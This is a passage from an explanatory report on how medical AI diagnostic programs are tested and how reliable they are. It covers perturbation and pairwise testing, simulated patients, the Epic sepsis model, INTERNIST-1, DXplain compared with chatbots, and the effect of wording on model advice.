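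The limit on the overall rate still holds despite this, because each test samples one run, as each use will. But a single pass is weaker evidence about a particular patient. If a program misses the invented patient's diagnosis on 1 run in 100, it will nearly always pass a single test. Showing that its miss rate for her is below 1% would take about 300 runs on her message alone, all without a miss.

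When the underlying model changes, the count of test cases used in the rule of three must start again. *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) warns that suppliers may modify a model without notice, and Ong and colleagues list the unknown effect of such changes among the problems for regulators. Old results are still informative if the two versions behave alike, but the rule of three cannot show whether they do.

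Limbic's researchers tested four foundation models, both alone and inside the company's layer of checks and instructions. Giese reports that the models varied in quality on their own but converged inside the layer. A developer with similar controls might therefore keep typical performance steady through an update. But similar average ratings provide very little evidence about failures that happen once in 10,000 uses, and the study had only 227 participants.

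### Comparing two answers when nobody knows the right one

Software testers have long faced the oracle problem, which is that they often do not know the correct output for a given input. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998 as a way around this problem. The tester asks how the output should change when the input changes, without having to know the correct output for either input. A perturbation test applies this idea by changing one aspect of an input and checking whether the output changes only when it should.

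For the invented patient, a tester could replace "water tablet" with "diuretic", change nothing else, and compare the program's lists of diagnoses for the two versions. If the program puts the drug first in one list and an infection first in the other, something is wrong, even if no doctor has decided which list is better. The tester should run each version several times, in case the difference comes from ordinary variation between runs.

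Other edits ought to change the answer. If her sodium goes from 121 to a normal 139, the program no longer has a low sodium to explain, and a list that stays exactly the same suggests that it ignored the result. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general rule as

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

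Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two inputs, $f$ is the program, $R_i$ is the relation between the inputs (such as "same meaning"), and $R_o$ is the relation the outputs should have (such as "same leading diagnosis").

The method takes little effort because one rule works on any number of cases. Cho and colleagues collected 191 rules from earlier research and used 36 of them to run about 561,000 tests of three language models, including a 2023 version of GPT-4, on non-medical tasks. On average, the models' outputs broke the rules in 18% of tests. They checked 937 of these violations by hand and judged only about 60% to be real faults.

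False alarms are likely in medicine too, because a small edit can change the clinical meaning. "Fluid tablet" is a safe substitute for "water tablet", but a careless synonym could change the meaning from a diuretic to a tablet for purifying water. A doctor therefore needs to approve the rules and check a sample of the edits, which is far less work than diagnosing every case.

A perturbation test can't detect an error that stays the same when the input changes. If a program wrongly attributes her low sodium to the trip however she words the message, it passes every rewording test. Cho and colleagues found that conventional tests with labelled answers caught more faults overall, although perturbation tests exposed some that the conventional tests had missed.

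Researchers have applied the method to medical models. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on 240 clinical cases, using six kinds of narrative change. The models had done equally well on the unaltered cases but diverged sharply on the altered ones. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) also covers edits that remove context or add conflicting details. The right response to these edits may be to ask the patient a question, so the tester has to specify more than whether the answer should change.

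### Covering every pair of findings

Changing one detail at a time misses errors that need two details together. Testing all pairs is much more manageable than testing all combinations. Thirty findings form

$$\binom{30}{2} = \frac{30 \times 29}{2} = 435$$

pairs. Each pair has four settings (both present, both absent, or either one alone), which makes 1,740 value pairs. A single test patient has a value for all thirty findings and so covers 435 value pairs at once. With careful selection, eight patients are enough to cover all 1,740.

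Covering larger groups of findings also takes far fewer tests than trying every combination. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with 34 yes/no variables. These have 17 billion combinations, but 33 tests cover every combination of values for any three variables.

Four patients can cover all pairs of three findings:

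| Test patient | Low sodium | Rash | Recent travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The set covers every pair, because any two columns contain all four combinations. But no row has low sodium, a rash and recent travel together, so the set leaves out the invented patient.

Testers accept such gaps because most faults in conventional software involve very few variables. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn studied 383 software-related US recalls of medical devices, including insulin pumps and heart monitors, from 1983 to 1997. According to the NIST guide, a single value triggered 66% of the medical device failures, and one or two values triggered 97%. One recalled pump failed only when four conditions occurred together, including a charged battery and the passing of 31 days.

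For other kinds of software, Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing pairs of variables may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more. They recommend testing combinations of four to six variables for critical systems, though NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that even this offers no guarantee.

The pattern seems unlikely to carry over to generative models. In conventional code, a fault often appears whenever a few conditions are all true, such as low pressure and high volume. A language model has no such short list of conditions, and any part of the message can affect how it processes the rest. Most of the medically invalid interactions that Liao and colleagues found involved three details.

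In a direct test, again outside medicine, Wan and Wang altered images in five ways (such as blur) and questions in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations of an image change with a question change for each of 1,500 questions. In one case, the model still correctly answered "black" after either a slight blur or a few misread letters alone, but answered "brown" when both were present.

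A low average failure rate can hide how many questions are vulnerable. On questions where they had passed every test of a single change, two Qwen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters failed fewer than 0.6% of the tests that combined changes, but they failed at least one such test on 26% to 29% of the questions. Sets of 25 tests that covered all pairs of settings found 53% to 57% of these vulnerable questions. Starting with the most severe changes found 65% to 68%, and ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80%.

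Covering every pair with only eight patients would also make those patients unrealistic, and possibly impossible, because each would have about half of the thirty findings. A developer could instead write a plausible case for each of the 1,740 value pairs, leaving out any pair that cannot occur. At five minutes each, a doctor could mark 1,740 cases in 145 hours. This would help find errors caused by pairs of findings, but it would not estimate how often real patients get a wrong answer.

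### Patients played by software

The discussion so far assumes that the input exists before the test begins, but a chatbot can ask for more input during the test. Suppose the old version of a program asked the invented patient about fever, and the new version asks where she travelled. A recording of the first conversation contains no answer to the new question. Giese says this is why a major update to an interactive device may require new study data, although developers can reuse fixed tests for its separate components.

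A simulated patient can answer new questions. The tester first writes a complete case, including facts the patient mentions only if asked, such as the name of a tablet she takes and a place she visited. A second language model plays the patient. The program under test talks with her and lists its diagnoses, which a doctor or a marking model compares with the diagnosis in the case. The tester can repeat this thousands of times and count how often the program asks about the tablet, or change one hidden fact and see whether the program's questions uncover it.

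According to Giese, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper mentions "virtual patient avatars" for this purpose, though the FDA says the paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO is a similar published example from medicine, although one model had the details of each case and simulated the hospital as well as the patient.

Success with simulated patients shows that a program can get the necessary facts from the patients its testers imagined. Real people forget things, answer a different question or leave halfway through. A language model playing the patient may be more cooperative than a real person and use more textbook phrases. If it comes from the same family as the program under test, the two may also share misunderstandings that a person would not have.

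Human participants avoid some of these problems but cost much more. In Limbic's study, 227 volunteers each had a live session with a licensed therapist, a language model, or the same model inside Limbic's layer. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. A developer could test a diagnostic chatbot in the same way, with trained actors who follow a script.

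### Searching for failures on purpose

Developers can also use software to search for inputs that make a model fail. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, built such a system. It starts with a medical exam question that the model has answered correctly, then picks one of six kinds of alteration, such as a distracting story, extra wrong options or a physiologically impossible measurement. If the model still answers correctly, the system tries another alteration or combines several, for up to five rounds.

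The team tested each model on 100 questions that it had first answered correctly. On average, the models ended up getting 94% of them wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, failing on 69%. The researchers also tried 192 open-ended health scenarios with marking criteria written by doctors. In more than 70% of cases, the search made the six best models break a criterion they had previously met. These were 2025-generation models, and newer ones may do better.

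None of these percentages is the chance that a patient gets a wrong answer. A search keeps going until something breaks, so its failure rate rises with the number of attempts. If a model failed on 20% of altered questions, and the attempts were independent, five attempts would break it on

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

of questions. A search that learns from each answer should do better still.

The individual failures are more useful than the percentage. Each is a specific input known to produce a wrong answer, which a random sample might take years to reveal. Doctors can judge whether a patient could plausibly write such a message, and developers can fix the fault and test every later version on the same input. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this method, with these six alterations and five rounds, found nothing. Developers can still compare two models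 fairly by running the same search on both.

### Cases written after training

All of these tests can mislead if the cases were in the model's training data. Miao and colleagues advise against testing on public datasets unless researchers can show that the model was not trained on the task, or the data appeared after its training. They suggest checking for memorisation by asking the model to reproduce large parts of a dataset, though a model that can't do this may still have memorised some of it.

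A new case no longer tests a program on unseen input once developers have used it to choose their instructions, even if it never enters the training data. If they try twenty versions of the instructions and keep whichever scores best on the new cases, they have fitted the program to those cases. Miao and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the instructions on a separate set and keeping the final test set untouched. Earlier studies used 5% of the data, or at least 50 to 100 samples, for the separate set.

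A random sample of recent cases from the clinic where the program will be used comes closest to what the rule of three requires. These cases are unlikely to be in the training data, and they reflect the clinic's mix of patients, at least until that mix changes. Microsoft's held-back journal cases only partly met the first condition and did not meet the second.

Fresh cases accumulate slowly because doctors have to confirm each diagnosis, which can take weeks. A clinic that collected 100 suitable cases a week would need almost six years to reach 30,000, and its AI supplier would probably have replaced the underlying model several times by then.

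## Are programs with structured inputs more reliable?

Free text is hard to test because nobody can list everything people might type. A form looks safer because it restricts what people can enter. Part of that advantage is real, since the same entries normally give the same result. The FDA describes non-generative models as "generally considered reproducible", whereas makers of generative devices may design them to give different outputs for the same input.

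Developers of a structured model can also describe the patients whose data they used to build it. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, note that a published paper or the model's information sheet typically gives the demographics of the development population. A hospital can compare these with the demographics of its own patients, which it could not do with the text used to train a foundation model.

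None of this guarantees a correct answer. Hospitals have used programs with structured inputs long enough for researchers to measure how often they fail, and their failures are often hard to notice.

### How INTERNIST-1 scored a patient

A team at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1 in the 1970s to cover all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes more than 500 disease profiles, which drew on about 3,550 findings and took 15 person-years of work.

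Each profile lists the findings that occur in a disease and gives each finding two ratings. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding suggests that disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Every finding also has an import, from 1 to 5, which is how important it is to explain the finding in any patient. The program converts these ratings into points and adds them up for each disease.

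| Rating | Finding present and in the profile (evoking strength) | Finding in the profile but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, a patient with a history of alcoholism (10 points), spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin (10), jaundice (4) and a fever (1) scores 25. Most people with the disease lose their appetite, so if the doctor enters that this patient has not, the score drops by 15 points, to 10. If the doctor enters nothing about appetite, the score stays at 25 and the program adds appetite to its list of possible questions. The program therefore handles "absent" and "unknown" differently, but a free-text message often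 leaves unclear which one applies.

The program could also check findings against each other, which a range check on a single field can't do. It used about 6,500 recorded relationships between findings. For example, if a user entered infrequent menstrual periods, the program presumed that the patient was female.

Suppose the same patient also has a rash with an import of 3. The profile for alcoholic hepatitis doesn't mention a rash, so the score falls from 10 to 0. If the disease did occasionally cause such a rash, and the compilers had listed it with an evoking strength of 0, the score would have risen by 1 instead of falling by 10. Myers, in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, called such omissions particularly troublesome, because the program could only treat an unlisted finding as one that does not occur in the disease. A structured program can therefore mishandle an unseen combination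 even when every entry is valid, because it counts an unrecorded link between a finding and a disease as evidence against the disease.

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program did about as well as clinicians at the treating hospital and worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print. The researchers concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

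The vocabulary was another obstacle because users had to enter exact terms, such as ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT. The successor program, QMR (Quick Medical Reference), accepted "PAI ABD RUQ", but users still had to describe the patient in terms the developers had defined. Myers also acknowledged that neither program handled time well. The developers could build timing into a single term, such as a blood transfusion two to six months before hepatitis B, but the invented patient's "started a new water tablet after my trip" would have needed its own term.

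### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that predicts sepsis. The model combined fields from the patient's record in a weighted sum, much like the one in the six-field form, and produced a new score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

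In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, so its sensitivity (the share of cases it caught) was 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and only about 12% of those involved sepsis.

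The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

When the model missed a patient with sepsis, staff saw no alert, just as they would for someone without it. Doctors had recognised and treated many of these patients anyway. But the model was supposed to catch the ones they overlooked, and it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases.

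In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons for the gap between the results. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two teams had defined sepsis differently. Strange inputs were therefore probably not the main cause of the gap, and a model can predict the wrong thing even when a form controls every input.

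Results also varied widely by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different kind of model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. Doctors could see the new version's alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the study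 used to define sepsis. That would have made the model look more accurate, but sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels, so the effect was probably small.

The cutoff needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With those cutoffs, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Each hospital also tunes its own copy, so the same entries can produce different scores at different hospitals. Scores are repeatable only within one version at one site. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

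The second version also has an explicit rule for a missing value. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because the scores vary too much without it. The study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was highest, the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of the total:

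$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.301) \approx 0.42$$

This gap is large, but the rule makes it visible, so a hospital can count the affected patients and try to run blood tests sooner.

### When the patients change but the fields do not

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals used the first version of the sepsis model on patients unlike those in its development data. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many.

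Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. That could explain the higher percentage, but not why daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 while the number of patients fell by 35%.

Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that turned the model off, call the extra alerts spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues measured only the number of alerts, not how many were wrong, and some COVID-19 patients were ill enough to need urgent attention anyway. A range check would not have helped, because 39°C is as valid an entry during a pandemic as before one.

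The letter by Finlayson and colleagues lists less dramatic causes of the same problem. Hospitals adopted more sensitive tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, so "troponin detected" no longer meant what it did when developers trained older models. A routine update to the record software can unintentionally affect a model by redefining a field it uses. Wider use of statins, which lower cholesterol, can make a heart-risk calculator overestimate risk.

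Some structured models cope with new kinds of patients. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a tool that helps doctors decide when to take blood cultures. The tool had never been trained on COVID-19 patients, yet its performance showed no decline over a year that included 328 of them. Its AUC was 0.78, within the 0.75 to 0.81 range of earlier tests, though this overall figure could hide worse results among those 328 patients. A new disease does less harm to a model's performance when the relationship between the model's inputs and its target stays mostly the same.

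### DXplain against ChatGPT and Gemini

The sepsis model answers one narrow question, so it can't show whether a form is better for producing a full list of diagnoses. Feldman and colleagues tested that directly by comparing DXplain with Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. They used 36 difficult cases from real patients at three academic medical centres. The cases were more than 20 years old, but as far as the team could establish, nobody had published them, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

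Each system produced 25 possible diagnoses per case, once with the laboratory results and once without. DXplain was also given two versions of the findings, the full set and only the relevant ones.

| System | Correct diagnosis in top 25, no lab results | In top 25, with lab results | In top 5, no lab results | In top 5, with lab results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 20 of 36 (56%) | 26 (72%) | 10 (28%) | 14 (39%) |
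| DXplain, relevant findings | 18 (50%) | 23 (64%) | 10 (28%) | 14 (39%) |
| GPT-4 | 15 (42%) | 23 (64%) | 7 (19%) | 13 (36%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 (39%) | 21 (58%) | 10 (28%) | 8 (22%) |

DXplain with all findings did best, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With 36 cases, the margin of error on a score such as 72% is about 15 percentage points either way. The hospital group where DXplain originated announced the result under the title *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI*, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

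DXplain also had considerable human help. After three doctors marked up each case, two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, translated the findings into its vocabulary. An ordinary user would probably do this less well. Feldman and colleagues say that doctors currently enter only the findings they think are relevant. In the version of the test limited to such findings, DXplain and GPT-4 tied at 23 cases when laboratory results were included.

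The GPT-4 figures may be just as fragile. Feldman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rutledge, who gave GPT-4 the same 36 cases and found the right diagnosis among its top six in 61% of them. They consider this close to their own 64%, but that figure is for the top 25, and their result for the top five was only 36%. One extra diagnosis on the list is unlikely to explain the gap between 36% and 61%, so the instructions, the version of the model or chance may have mattered more than the difference between GPT-4 and DXplain.

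The systems missed different cases. DXplain listed the diagnosis for at least one version of 27 of the 36 cases, GPT-4 for 24 and Gemini for 22. DXplain found 7 of the 12 that GPT-4 missed and 9 of the 14 that Gemini missed, while GPT-4, Gemini or both found 6 of the 9 that DXplain missed. Together the three systems found 33, but a doctor would have had to read up to 75 suggestions per case to benefit.

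All 36 diagnoses were in DXplain's knowledge base, and the team could trace its misses to specific causes:

- For cryoglobulinaemia, in which abnormal blood proteins clump together in the cold, the profile lacked one of the patient's antibody findings. This is the kind of omission that Myers had described in INTERNIST-1.
- A patient with aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, had had chest pain for three weeks. DXplain gave too much weight against the disease for lasting that long.
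- A patient with bleeding around the brain had been ill for an unusual two weeks, had none of the classic findings, and had a scan that showed no bleed.
- In several cases a rare disease had caused only vague findings such as fever and chills, and DXplain ranked common diseases first.

DXplain's developers can add the missing antibody finding or correct the weight for a long illness. Feldman and colleagues could not give a comparable list of faults for the chatbots, whose errors do not trace back to a particular entry. DXplain's clearest advantage in this study is probably that developers can find and repair its faults, although it was not significantly more accurate than the chatbots.

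No one seems to have published a rerun of this comparison with 2026 models. Newer studies mostly compare language models with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study that tested 21 of them on 29 standard cases during 2025. According to HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026), they were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing possible diagnoses, which is DXplain's main task. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), Cai, Bi and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but again no structured program.

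### Symptom checkers

Symptom checkers are websites or apps where members of the public enter their symptoms and get possible diagnoses, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. They traditionally ran on fixed rules, but newer ones increasingly include generative AI. If structured input made programs accurate, the older ones should be consistently accurate.

Programs with structured inputs are not more reliable. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a systematic review that compared how well symptom checkers, language models and laypeople judged urgency. Average accuracy was moderate for all three, but accuracy varied most among the symptom checkers. The checker tested in the same article was right in 91% of cases based on real patients whom an earlier triage had sorted wrongly. The quality of a program's questions and rules evidently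 matters more than whether it uses a form.

Most of this evidence is weak. In the first systematic study, in 2015, a researcher entered 45 written cases into each program. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, most later studies followed the same procedure. This procedure doesn't test how a worried person decides which box describes the pain. In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue that studies should instead recruit people at home before they fall ill and record their symptoms as they occur, and that most past samples were too small.

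Developers can also make a language model more repeatable by reducing the randomness in its output. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested this on Japanese symptom descriptions. The advice became more consistent, but the model still underestimated the urgency of cases with warning signs. A repeatable error is easier for testers to find, but until they find it, it affects every patient who enters the same information.

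A hospital that chooses a program with structured inputs can therefore expect a definable scope and consistent answers from a given version at a given site. It still has to measure accuracy on its own patients, and again whenever its patients, tests or record software change.

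## How much do wording and missing, irrelevant or false details change the answer?

A program that accepts free text receives signs of the writer's mood and typing skill along with the symptoms, whereas a form records the same entries regardless of either. The invented patient's sodium would be 121 whether she described her fatigue, rash and water tablet in capitals, with spelling mistakes, or with an apology for wasting the doctor's time.

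Researchers have used perturbation tests to measure how changes to the input affect the answer. Some changes keep the clinical facts the same, while others omit a finding, add an irrelevant remark or insert something false.

### Typing errors, capitals and colourful language

In June 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues published *The Medium is the Message*, one of the most detailed tests of wording. They took 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from a Reddit forum, leaving out conditions that affect only one sex. They made nine altered versions of each. One swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one added hedging ("uncertain" language) and one made the message more dramatic ("colourful" language). The other five added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put everything in lower case or in capitals.

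GPT-4, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times. The researchers extracted three yes/no recommendations from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a medical resource such as a test or referral.

Some of these recommendations would have changed on a second run anyway, so the researchers also ran the original messages again and compared the two rates of change:

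$$\text{added change} = P(T_{\text{altered}} \neq T_{\text{original}}) - P(T_{\text{repeat}} \neq T_{\text{original}})$$

Here $T$ is the recommendation. Suppose typing errors change it for 15 patients in 100, and repeating the original question changes it for 8. The typing errors then account for 7 percentage points.

The table shows the four models' averages, in percentage points above the repeat-run rate. The last column covers patients whom the models newly told to manage at home, although clinicians had advised more care.

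| Alteration | Self-management advice changed | Visit advice changed | Test or referral advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
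| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The researchers reported an average shift in self-management advice of about 7 to 9 points. Colourful language had the largest effect, at about 13 points, but it also made the messages 10% to 15% longer, so the models received extra words as well as a different tone. Capitals and extra spaces, which change the tokens a model receives but add no words, still shifted the advice by 5 to 6 points.

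A change of advice can make a patient safer or less safe, so the researchers separately counted changes that reduced care. In these cases, the model newly advised managing at home, or stopped advising a clinician visit or a test or referral. Averaged over the alterations, and again compared with repeat runs, reduced care rose by 4.6 points for self-management, 3.8 for visits and 1.0 for tests and referrals. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so other errors must have become rarer, and a benchmark that reported only accuracy would have missed the shift towards less care.

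The effects also differed between women and men. Advice on whether to see a clinician changed more often for women under most alterations, and the models more often wrongly stopped advising women to go. Self-management advice varied more for men in several tests, but the models wrongly told a greater share of women to manage at home. When the message contained extra spaces, the error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men. When the researchers removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender, similar gaps appeared between the patients it guessed were women and those it guessed were men, so deleting words such as "she" may not make the advice fairer.

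The sample is fairly small. Llama 3 8B also wrote four of the alterations and extracted the recommendations, so some of the measured change may come from its mistakes. In a separate experiment with about 1,300 exam-style cases, some presented as simulated conversations, altered wording reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points. Every alteration, from exclamation marks to a swap of gender, reduced accuracy by between 5 and 9 points in every format. The similarity of these losses is a little suspicious, because a fault in how the researchers processed all the altered cases would produce the same pattern.

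### Are clinicians steadier?

Doctors also respond to the way patients talk, so a fair test has to give doctors the same altered messages as the models. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 versions of 200 cases to 36 medical students and four models, again including GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3. Three students read each version, and no student saw the same case twice.

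The researchers concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students. Their main measure was mutual information, which is how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to another. It is a poor way to compare the two groups because anyone who nearly always gives the same answer will score low. A model that advises self-management for 2% of patients and never changes its answer between versions scores only 0.14 bits, while a student who advises it for half the patients and changes one answer in five scores 0.28. The models in this study almost never recommended self-management, so their low scores on that question may reflect caution more than instability.

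Changing the format of the case shifted the students' average recommendations more than the models'. The researchers had two AI agents act out a conversation between doctor and patient, and GPT-4 summarised what the patient said. Students who read these summaries recommended self-management over 30% more often than those who read the original case, and tests or referrals about 20% less often. The models' average recommendations barely changed. The summaries may have omitted or understated important findings. If so, a hospital that uses AI to summarise notes could change its doctors' decisions without anyone noticing.

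*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from September 2026, used ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience instead of medical students. It also replaced mutual information with accuracy, measured against the majority opinion of three physicians on the unaltered case. Random variation between runs can't easily explain a fall in average accuracy, since it should affect the original and altered versions equally. The team also took the majority of three answers from each model.

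On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, by 16. MedGemma-27B, a larger version of the model described earlier, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, but its accuracy never fell by more than 4 points.

The errors were in the opposite direction from those in the 2025 study. Most of the five models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altered wording often made this worse. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer can't correct for wording by making a model a fixed amount more cautious. They don't show that newer models tend to recommend too much care, because they tested mostly different models and obtained recommendations in different ways.

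### When tone is a symptom

The way a patient writes can be clinical evidence. A sodium of 121 can cause confusion, so if the invented patient normally writes carefully, a muddled message full of typing errors could be a symptom. "Colourful" language may mean worse pain. A model could therefore be right to change its advice when the wording changes in these ways.

Gourabathina and colleagues repeated their analysis using only cases where the alteration did not change the physicians' majority recommendation. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, 1.3 for MedGemma, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

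The physicians were steady here partly because the selection removed the cases where their majority had changed. The models' losses are more informative because they occurred in cases where experienced doctors saw no reason to change the advice. GPT-4o's loss was much smaller than the 10 points it lost with colourful language on the full set. But the smaller figure averages four alterations, including gender changes, so the difference doesn't show how much of the original loss was a reasonable response to tone.

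Agreement on a yes/no recommendation also doesn't prove that two messages mean the same thing. Preserving meaning is hard even when that is the goal. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, had a language model rewrite 60 triage cases in a patient's voice, with instructions not to add or remove a fact. A physician found that eight rewrites had altered the urgency or the content, for example by weakening the link in time between symptoms and test results, and the team replaced them.

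### Rewordings that keep every fact

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) checked more carefully than most that rewording a question preserved its meaning. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions, with changes such as expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones and reordering sentences. Three language-inference models then tested whether the original and the new version each implied the other, and at least two of the three had to agree. After further checks by two language models and a clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 versions remained.

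The researchers tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They read each model's answer directly from the probabilities it gave to the five option letters, which involves no random choice, so every change of answer came from the wording. They used three measures:

- Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity is the share of rewordings that change the model's answer. It averaged between 7% and 17%, depending on the model and the question set.
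- Confidence variation is the average change in the probability the model gives its chosen answer. It was between 4 and 9 percentage points.
- Worst-case instability is the share of questions for which the model is right on at least one version and wrong on at least one other. It ranged from 15% to 37%.

The worst-case figure is larger because each question had about nine rewordings, and one changed answer was enough for the question to count. But if each rewording independently had a 10% chance of changing the answer, about 60% of questions would have had at least one change. The observed figures are lower partly because they ignore switches from one wrong answer to another. They also suggest that rewording easily changes the answers to some questions, while many others are quite stable.

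Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones were among the most disruptive changes. Everyday terms are a concern because patients may write "water tablet", while much of a model's medical training data uses "diuretic". Spelling out or shortening abbreviations usually had less effect. Some models with extra medical training were less sensitive to these changes than the general models they came from, but others were more sensitive.

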